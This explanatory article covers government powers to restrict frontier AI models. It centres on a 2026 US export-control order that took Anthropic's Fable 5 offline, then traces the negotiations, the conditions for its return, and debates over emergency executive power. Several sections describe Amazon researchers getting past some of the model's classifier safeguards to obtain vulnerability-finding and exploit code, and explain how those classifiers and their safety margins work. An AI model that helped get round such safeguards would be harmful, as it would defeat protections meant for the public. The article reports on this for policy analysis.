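# Government powers to restrict access to frontier AI systems, and how to limit them

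## What it means for a government to restrict access to an AI model

A government restricts access to an AI model when it stops or limits the model's development, release or use, for everyone or for named groups of people. The disputed measures concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Laws define these models by the computing power used to train them, their cost, or their tested abilities.

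Until recently, governments mostly controlled the chips that AI runs on rather than the models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline worldwide. The legal scholar Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this was the first time a government had enforced export controls to govern access to an AI model. Five months later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released proposals that would let state officials order an emergency shutdown, as Jefferson Public Radio reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

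### Where a government can act

The earliest point at which a government can restrict access is training, when a developer runs huge amounts of data through a model on thousands of chips. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. A government can demand notice of a large training run, require permission for it, or ban runs above a set amount of computing power. It can also restrict the supply of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests reserving the most advanced chips for developers who submit to oversight. The main argument for acting this early, made in *The Closing Window* (2026), is that containing a catastrophically dangerous model once it exists could mean monitoring even small clusters of chips, which would be far more burdensome than never training it. The drawback is that nobody knows yet what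 the model will be able to do, so a rule has to use computing power as a rough stand-in for the model's abilities.

A developer can use a trained model internally before any customer sees it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Staff often work with versions that comply with any request, and a company may let such a system edit the company's code or launch further training runs. Outsiders see almost none of this. Kwon and Casper compared four legal frameworks and found gaps in all of them. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would apply its enforcement only to models released externally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover internal use but leave key words such as "extensively" undefined. Officials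 cannot suspend an internal use they do not know about.

The developer then releases the model, and how it does so determines how much a later order can achieve. It can publish the weights, so that anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model, or it can keep the weights on its own servers and sell hosted access over the internet. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a hosted user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code.

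Suppose officials learn that a model is helping criminals break into hospital networks. If the model is hosted, the company that controls the service can cut off every customer the same day. Anthropic did roughly this in June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) puts the arrival of the government's letter at 5:21 in the afternoon, and the models were unavailable within hours. If the company had published the model's weights a month earlier, it could still take down the download page and delete its own copy, but thousands of people, some of them abroad, may already have the file and can keep using it without the company's help.

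California's proposal acknowledges this difficulty for models already running on independent servers, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likens published weights to encryption software rather than to uranium-enrichment centrifuges, and argues that closing access to them pushes the problem into places that are harder to govern. That argument is strongest after the weights have been published. A developer can obey an order not to publish weights about as easily as an order to suspend a hosted service, so restricting access to weights depends almost entirely on acting before their release.

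The most precise way for a government to restrict access is by account. Companies already sort their users this way. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 ran on the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted for trusted users in cyber defence. A government could order similar sorting, or require the kind of identity checks that banks make on their customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews proposals to require such checks from cloud companies that rent out computing power. These checks suit a handful of large customers who book chips for long training jobs. Everyday use of a model is much harder to police because it consists of huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by other programs.

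### Whom an order cuts off

Some orders require a developer to halt a training run, withhold the model's weights, or withdraw the service from everyone. Others leave the model running but bar certain users, as the June order did on the basis of nationality. The Harvard Law Review essay explains that under the "deemed export" rule in US law, a company that shares controlled technology or source code with a foreigner in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department's letter drew on this idea, and its restrictions covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees.

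A government can also restrict access for a single sector. In March 2026, during a dispute over how the military might use Anthropic's models, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies using the models could no longer do business with the department (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Other customers could still buy the models, but defence contractors had to give them up or lose their contracts.

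A government can also restrict access based on purpose. One export rule restricts certain transactions that serve military intelligence in listed countries, including Russia and China. The Commerce Department cited that rule in its June letter, but according to the Harvard Law Review essay, the letter covered foreign nationals of every country and named no military-intelligence use.

A restriction on certain users or purposes is narrower than a withdrawal for everyone only if the provider can tell who or what it covers. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell its users apart by nationality, so an order barring foreigners meant withdrawing access for everyone. A restriction based on purpose is even harder to apply, because the provider would have to know what each user is using the model for.

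### The legal form

Five different instruments are easily confused, partly because Americans use the word "order" for more than one of them.

Presidential executive orders generally direct officials and agencies and affect private people only indirectly, according to *Executive Orders and Proclamations*, a guide from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. They have legal effect only if they rest on a power the President already holds. For example, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to build classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. It also directs them to design a voluntary framework under which developers can show a model to the government up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly states that it does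 not authorise mandatory licensing. The law journal Just Security argues that the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one to create such a scheme.

A regulation is a general rule that an agency makes under a statute, and it binds everyone it covers. The agency usually publishes a draft and takes comments before making the rule final. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put some model weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May.

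A licence requirement makes an activity unlawful without prior permission. The term refers to what the government demands, not the type of document it uses, and an agency can impose the requirement on a whole industry or on one firm. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) calls the industry-wide version "approval regulation" and compares it to drug approval, in which a company must show that its product is safe before selling it. If the government does nothing under such a scheme, the model stays off the market, whereas the release can go ahead if stopping it requires a government order.

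From here on, "restriction order" means a binding access restriction that the executive addresses to a named company. The June measure was a restriction order issued as an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that a given export now needs a licence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the requirement as covering both the models and the provision of access to them. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. It can also be confidential, in which case other developers cannot read a rule that may later be applied to them.

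Last, officials can ask a company to restrict access. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI said that it did so at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only, since OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks before. The timing gave OpenAI a reason to comply, though it does not prove that anyone made a threat. A request can restrict access as effectively as an order while leaving a court very little to examine. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the voluntary framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

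### Four ways to bound the power

The law can limit any restriction by specifying what triggers it, what it covers, how long it lasts and how it is reviewed. California's November 2026 proposal for emergency shutdowns addresses all four, and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* sets out the terms. The state has no power to order such shutdowns today, and its legislature would have to create one.

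The trigger is the finding that an official must make before the order is lawful. In California, the official would have to find compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that humans lose control of the system. Jefferson Public Radio reports a further condition, that the company has refused to contain the danger itself. The trigger is separate from the test for which models a law covers. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", but a covered model may give no cause for withdrawing it.

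An order's scope is the model, functions, users and places it may cover. The Californian drafters ask for the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. A patch and closer monitoring might be enough for a narrow jailbreak (a trick that bypasses a model's safeguards in one kind of case), and Rasser proposes this response.

Drafters can have a restriction end when the danger passes or at a set deadline, which lawyers call a sunset. California would have officials rescind a shutdown once the imminent danger has passed. Rasser would have orders lapse if the government misses its deadlines for proving its case. The first approach requires someone in government to decide that the danger is over, and an official who lifts an order too early will take the blame for whatever follows. With a sunset, the order ends unless someone justifies keeping it.

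Review means that someone other than the official who issued the order can examine it and set it aside. This is usually a court, though the Center for American Progress also wants Congress to be able to override the order. A California order would take effect immediately and stay in force while judges considered it, but the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Speed matters a great deal because a company whose main product is offline gains little from winning its case a year later.

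These limits can partly substitute for one another. An official who can act on weak evidence has only modest power if the restriction covers one function of a model and lasts three days, with a hearing on the fourth. Being able to impose a worldwide ban with no end date on the same evidence would be a much greater power.

### Acting on thin evidence

A low-threshold ground is a legal reason for restricting access that a government can invoke on weak, uncertain or unquantified evidence of risk, before any harm has happened. "The model may pose a risk to national security" would be an example if the law sets no minimum for how likely or how large the risk must be.

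Triggers of this sort are attractive for frontier AI because the harm could be quick and very large. Mark and Scher point out that governments have usually adapted to new technology after a disaster. The United States, for example, created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. They argue that waiting for a comparable AI disaster may be too late, since a society might not recover from a system that outstrips human intelligence. Their argument concerns the extreme case and is weaker for a model that merely finds software flaws faster than its rivals. Even with such a model, though, an attack can spread before officials can assemble proof.

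The other reason is that the evidence available before release is poor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained, or even deployed. Tests of safeguards can also miss problems. Anthropic reported that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's protections without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but said in the same statement that somebody would probably find one eventually. A clean test record is therefore weak evidence of safety, and an official who insists on strong evidence of danger may get it only after people have been harmed.

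But the uncertainty also counts against a low threshold. Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, and that recalling models on such a finding would halt practically all new releases. The company had an obvious interest in saying so. Still, if every frontier model has this weakness, finding it in one cannot show that the model is more dangerous than the rest, and officials can decide at their own discretion whom to shut down. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that this power to sanction AI companies currently has few clear limits.

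Clear limits also carry risks. Digital Watch warns that too weak a standard for restricting access makes the release of any model unpredictable, while too strict a standard leaves dangerous systems in use for too long. Limits must be able to stop an official who is determined to act, perhaps on secret evidence and against a company the government dislikes. They must also leave the government able to stop a dangerous model in time, and it is unclear whether they can do both.

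## The 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

### Claude Mythos Preview and Executive Order 14409

The June order had its origins in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and warned of what the model could do in cyberattacks. The company judged existing safeguards too weak for a public release and let only a handful of organisations use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

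Until then the Trump administration had wanted AI developed at full speed. Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) reported in May that Mythos had softened that position, though officials remained divided about how to respond. A May draft of an executive order would have given the government access to the most capable models for up to 90 days before other partners received them, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. The White House seemed ready to sign in late May and had already invited AI executives, but abruptly postponed, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). President Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the period of government access fell to 30 days and that the Secretary of Commerce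 was added to the officials to be consulted.

Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber-defence agency CISA 60 days to build the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework. Models that cross a threshold on the benchmark become "covered frontier models". Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

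Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model still in development would count as covered. Besides giving the government early access, the developer could work with officials to choose the other trusted partners, which let the government help decide who got a new model first.

Besides the clause disclaiming mandatory licensing, the order has a general provision near the end that preserves agencies' existing legal authority. The order therefore created no new power to block a model, but the Commerce Department kept the powers it already had, and it acted against Anthropic ten days later.

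### The launch of 9 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, almost two months before the voluntary framework's deadline. It released Fable 5 to everyone, but gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was the first widespread release from a class of models that Anthropic had initially deemed too dangerous for the public, as Nolan noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026).

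The case for releasing Fable 5 rested on its safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's fullest account of the episode, explains how they work. The company trains the model to decline dangerous requests and runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks like a harmful cybersecurity task. Classifiers sometimes miss harmful requests and sometimes block harmless ones. Anthropic therefore set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a trick that got slightly past the boundary would probably still reach only harmless material. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that the false alarms would annoy customers. In the month before the launch, it also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem.

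The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had both helped test these safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also began keeping customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, at some commercial cost, so it could investigate jailbreaks the testing had missed.

### The letter of 12 June

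Within three days of the launch, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials had some reason to take the report seriously, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, and stood to lose if Fable 5 failed.

The only accounts of the telephone discussions that followed come from unnamed officials. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*, a second-hand summary of the press reporting, gives this sequence. A White House official said the administration had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt it had "proof". Officials urged Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily and work with them on the weakness. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information, and did not commit to withdrawing it. Treasury Secretary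 Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". The administration imposed the controls shortly afterwards.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic that Friday evening. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, and gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the department sent it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government did not publish the text. The public first learned of its terms from Anthropic.

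The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites reports that Anthropic had as little as ninety minutes to comply, while Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. Either way, the company had no time to build a check on its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers that evening and left its other models running.

### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. They disagree about how dangerous the result was and whether Anthropic refused to deal with it.

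The fullest public version of the administration's account comes from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, whose remarks Rozenshtein presents alongside Anthropic's. According to Sacks, a partner that both the company and the government trusted had demonstrated the jailbreak, and officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, but Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak gave the user something close to a working cyber weapon and accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. The Atlantic Council quotes a senior White House official who, speaking anonymously to Politico, called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

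Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its statement of 12 June. It said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that nobody had shown it a case that led to harm. The company called the order a misunderstanding, but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute by Congress.

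Eighteen days later, *Redeploying Fable 5* added that in one case in Amazon's report, the model had not only found a flaw but also written code showing how to exploit it. The first statement had left this out, and it is closer to what the administration had described. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On Anthropic's account, the jailbreak had reached only into the safety margin, where the classifiers block routine defensive work as a precaution.

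These comparisons are the most specific evidence either side has made public. If they are right, taking Fable 5 offline denied attackers very little, at least with respect to Amazon's finding. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in that result. Officials could also reasonably have worried at the time that a model with one gap in its safeguards three days after launch might have others that exposed more, and the tests don't rule that out. Anthropic replies that testing before the launch found no universal jailbreak, and that its other layers of defence would limit the damage from a narrow one.

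Anthropic has some outside support. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter making the same point about other models, according to the Atlantic Council. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that account is fair, the department's own testers thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as a national security problem two weeks earlier. The administration has published no technical finding that contradicts this. It may hold evidence that it cannot release, but outsiders cannot assess it.

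The two accounts of the telephone calls differ less than they seem to. If Amodei asked for more time and promised nothing, an official who feared an attack that weekend could fairly call that a refusal, and a chief executive who had heard only a verbal description of the problem could fairly call it a reasonable question.

The motive for the order is also disputed. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. These facts fit the suspicion that officials were punishing a company they disliked. But two weeks later the administration also asked OpenAI, which had no such quarrel on record, to hold back its newest model. This suggests that at least some officials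 were worried about the technology itself.

### How the models came back

Anthropic and the government negotiated for just over two weeks, while Anthropic worked with officials and Amazon to train a new classifier targeting the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too limited to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

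The government first eased the order on 26 June, and only for Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief compute officer that the talks had yielded "significant progress" and that the company could release the model to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the letter. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, though only to a small group of American organisations.

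The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations while Anthropic continued to negotiate access for its other partners, including those abroad.

The restrictions were lifted with conditions. In a letter seen by Reuters and reported by the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose restrictions if the company broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. The second ground is very broad, because Anthropic could lose the model again even if it kept every commitment.

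Lutnick publicly described the outcome as an approval. In a post quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), he wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" and to ensure "alignment" across the government. Bove (2026) reports that he also spoke of the model's alignment with US interests. Lutnick's wording fits a licensing system, which the President had disclaimed in an order signed four weeks earlier.

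Axios also noted at the time that outsiders couldn't tell what Anthropic had changed to address the department's concern about foreign nationals. Anthropic may have changed nothing specific to them. The order barred users by nationality, but the fix Anthropic describes limits what the model will do for anyone, and foreigners got Fable 5 back on the same day as Americans. This suggests that the department's real concern was the jailbreak, and that it restricted access by nationality because that was how it could act.

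Anthropic published its own list of commitments, which it describes as a mix of existing work and new proposals. For models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help the evaluators. It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks, set aside computing power for government research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. No such scale existed in June, which the company argued left governments without an agreed standard for when to act.

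The Atlantic Council points out that little of this settlement is on the public record. The department usually explains export restrictions in the Federal Register, but it negotiated this one in private and left no guidance for the next company.

### GPT-5.6 and the framework nobody has published

On 26 June, the same day that the government partially cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small preview at the government's request. Axios describes those who received it as "approved customers", which does not make clear how large a part officials played in approving them. The government's role is clearer with Mythos 5, because Anthropic needed Lutnick's letter before it could restore access to anyone. Executive Order 14409 had provided for developers and officials to choose early partners together, but only for companies that volunteered, and under a framework that did not yet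 exist. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted until July, when OpenAI had clearance for a wider release.

The framework was due on 1 August. An administration official said it was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and its completion was the last action the June order required. On 3 August, Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it.

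Some of the framework's contents have leaked. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), companies can voluntarily submit closed models, whose weights are not published, for government review on agreed security terms. The framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. It therefore does little about Chinese developers, whose open models are already in circulation, and the administration was negotiating separately over the use of those models. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

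Hale (2026) reported on 3 September, in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, that Protect Democracy, a US advocacy group, had sued federal agencies over the undisclosed framework. A week later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the text was still secret, and Conner found no change on 13 October. By then, outsiders still could not establish which models the framework covered, or whether a company that joined could also show its model to a foreign government. By early December, no release had been reported.

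### Later models, the September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Anthropic released its next frontier models without a public confrontation. On 1 September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It later put a further version on general sale, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic had itself chosen, before the June order, to offer a guarded model to the public and a less guarded one to selected users. The terms of 30 June also covered future models, so Anthropic presumably consulted officials about these releases too, but neither side has published details of any discussions. No second order like the one in June has become public.

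In the autumn the White House turned to promises that companies make about their own conduct. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts this "self-policing" with the government scrutiny that the June order had set up. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

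- internal controls that monitor models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that reads the audits and has problems fixed.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four layers gives an official the power to delay or withdraw a model. Trump's two executive orders of the same day did not give officials that power either. One told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the other concerned a government website.

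On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. The group has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), it will also review how agencies learn of breaches and jailbreaks, which bears directly on the events of June, and recommend better ways to respond, including under existing government powers. Export controls are one such power, so the report could recommend rules for using them again.

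Clayton's remarks suggest he favours a less restrictive approach. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that, a few days before his appointment, he rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law could deal with harms from AI. The FTC has meanwhile opened an investigation of several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Such an investigation can compel testimony and documents, but is far slower than the letter of 12 June.

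The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when task force members met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's list. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will implement the controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards, and they will aim to have the board committee meet.

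Reports of another informal request emerged the same week. On 2 December the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, as PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The NSA did not immediately respond to questions about it. In a joint statement of 5 December, published by OpenAI, the two companies said that they had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and were withholding their methods. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries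 from making the same discoveries, and they appeared to be continuing their tests. If the New York Times is right, two companies have now turned down a request from a security agency, and no order against either has come to light.

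## The case for a broad power that can be used early

The officials behind the June order think the executive should be free to judge when a model is too dangerous to leave in use. Some campaigners and researchers who fear an AI catastrophe also want the government to act early, but they care less about who gives the order than about whether anyone can give it before people are hurt. Both groups would let officials restrict a model on grounds that are easy to meet.

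### Knowledge, speed and surprise

One argument for executive discretion is that the executive runs the intelligence agencies, so it may know things about a model's users that the developer doesn't. In the June letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick expressed the fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter. The news outlet Semafor also heard that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Such a group might use the model's answers to train a rival model, a technique called distillation. Explaining such a suspicion publicly could reveal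 how American agencies came by it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's model-testing centre.

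Two press reports cast doubt on whether secret intelligence decided the matter. Anthropic told Semafor that officials never raised Chinese access to Mythos in the talks about the jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved its deployment. If so, the government, which was the best-informed party, reversed itself within three days, and the only new evidence publicly known came from Amazon. Rasser argues that without an institution to check such reports, a private company's unvalidated claims can dictate government action. Kessler may be right that officials did their own work, but nobody outside the government can confirm it.

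Speed is a stronger argument. The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licences. Kessler told the committee that an "is informed" letter needs no formal sign-off from them, and that no interagency review took place in June. That let the Commerce Department act about a day after officials learned of Amazon's finding. If attackers already have a working method, waiting for sign-offs gives them more time to use it. The need for speed can justify acting in the first few days before anyone else has examined the evidence, but it does much less to justify going without outside review for the rest of the nineteen days that Fable 5 was offline.

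Officials also face threats that no statute can list in advance. In June the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law that lets it control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. Nobody listing dangers in 2018 would have included a way around a commercial chatbot's safeguards. A law limited to listed dangers would have given officials no power to act, though lawyers dispute whether even the broad 2018 law covered this case. Congress could write a statute that covers any threat of mass harm, however new, but still requires evidence of the threat and limits how long an order lasts.

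Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to game the criteria. A developer that knows the test and the threshold can train its model to score just below it, and an attacker who reads the criteria can learn which abilities officials are watching. This is a good reason to keep test questions secret, as Executive Order 14409 does with its classified benchmark, but a weaker reason to keep the legal standard secret.

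The last step in the administration's argument is that the power to restrict models gives it leverage in bargaining with developers. One congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward under a voluntary framework. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the framework. According to Londono, Emil Michael, a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, has said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

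On a sympathetic reading, this threat spares the industry a licensing scheme. Most developers can release models as they like, and only a company that ignores a warning gets a letter. Kessler told the same committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". President Trump put the position more bluntly in a September post, writing that AI needs no control other than a strong and smart president, and that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies (quoted in Scripps News, *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*). It was the third time in three days that he had rejected calls for safety rules (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

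The threat did produce a result in June. David Sacks said that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the jailbreak, and Anthropic had a new classifier ready in just over two weeks. But it might have built the same classifier with the model still online. The larger problem is that a company's refusal to cooperate doesn't mean it is releasing a dangerous model. It might refuse because officials have misread the evidence. Michael's test would put a developer with a safe model and bad relations with Washington at greater risk of restriction than a cooperative developer with a dangerous model.

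### Emergency discretion

The administration's defence resembles a general theory of emergency power that two American law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, developed with terrorism and financial collapse in mind. To describe how governments behave in crises, their *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009) compares the American responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. Both times Congress delegated large new powers to the executive, which the paper attributes to broad political processes rather than to legal or constitutional constraints. Its explanation draws on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who held that legislatures and courts "come too late" in a crisis. The libertarian Mises Institute's critical review of their later book, *The Executive Unbound*, quotes the reasoning that conditions change at maximum speed in an emergency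 and legislatures cannot adjust policy fast enough. In Lawfare's *The Executive Unbound, Pandemic Edition*, Posner and Vermeule quote their earlier conclusion that legislators, judges and the public will, as a "practically inevitable" result, hand over sweeping power in serious crises.

Posner and Vermeule also argue that the other branches should defer to the executive. *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, summarises the argument of their book *Terror in the Balance*. They hold that the executive makes national security decisions faster and, on average, better than Congress or the courts. It will sometimes be wrong, but they argue that judges and legislators who try to correct it will not, on average, make things better. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that criticises the book, their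 argument assumes that the executive errs no more often in a crisis than at other times, while courts become more likely to strike the wrong balance.

The theory has some force when applied to June. If Anthropic had gone to a judge on the morning after the order, the judge would have had a weekend to assess exploit code, a classifier's error rate and perhaps intelligence about a Chinese group. The Commerce Department could ask the NSA and its own model testers. The judge would have had little basis for thinking his guess better than the department's, and wrongly restoring access might have let an attack through.

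Posner and Vermeule's case for deference also relies on a trade-off between security and liberty. They doubt that there is any "slack" left, meaning security the government could still gain without giving up liberty. The Brennan Center finds it hard to believe that the executive has already found and removed every inefficiency. The June episode supports the critics, because the eventual fix blocked the technique Amazon had reported and let everyone go on using the model, though it also caused more false alarms. However, this fix did not exist on 12 June, which supports a restriction lasting until it was ready.

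A harder question for the theory is who decides that there is an emergency. Posner and Vermeule write that they never thought a president could do whatever he wanted at any time, and that crises were a special case, though one that could spill over beyond an "often ambiguous" crisis period. *Manufactured Emergencies* (2020), in the Yale Law Journal, points out that the United States had by then been in one state of emergency or another for forty years, and warns that presidents can easily invent a crisis to unlock extraordinary powers. Frontier AI makes the spillover worse even if every official is honest, because developers release a more capable model every few months, and treating each release as an emergency would make the crisis period permanent.

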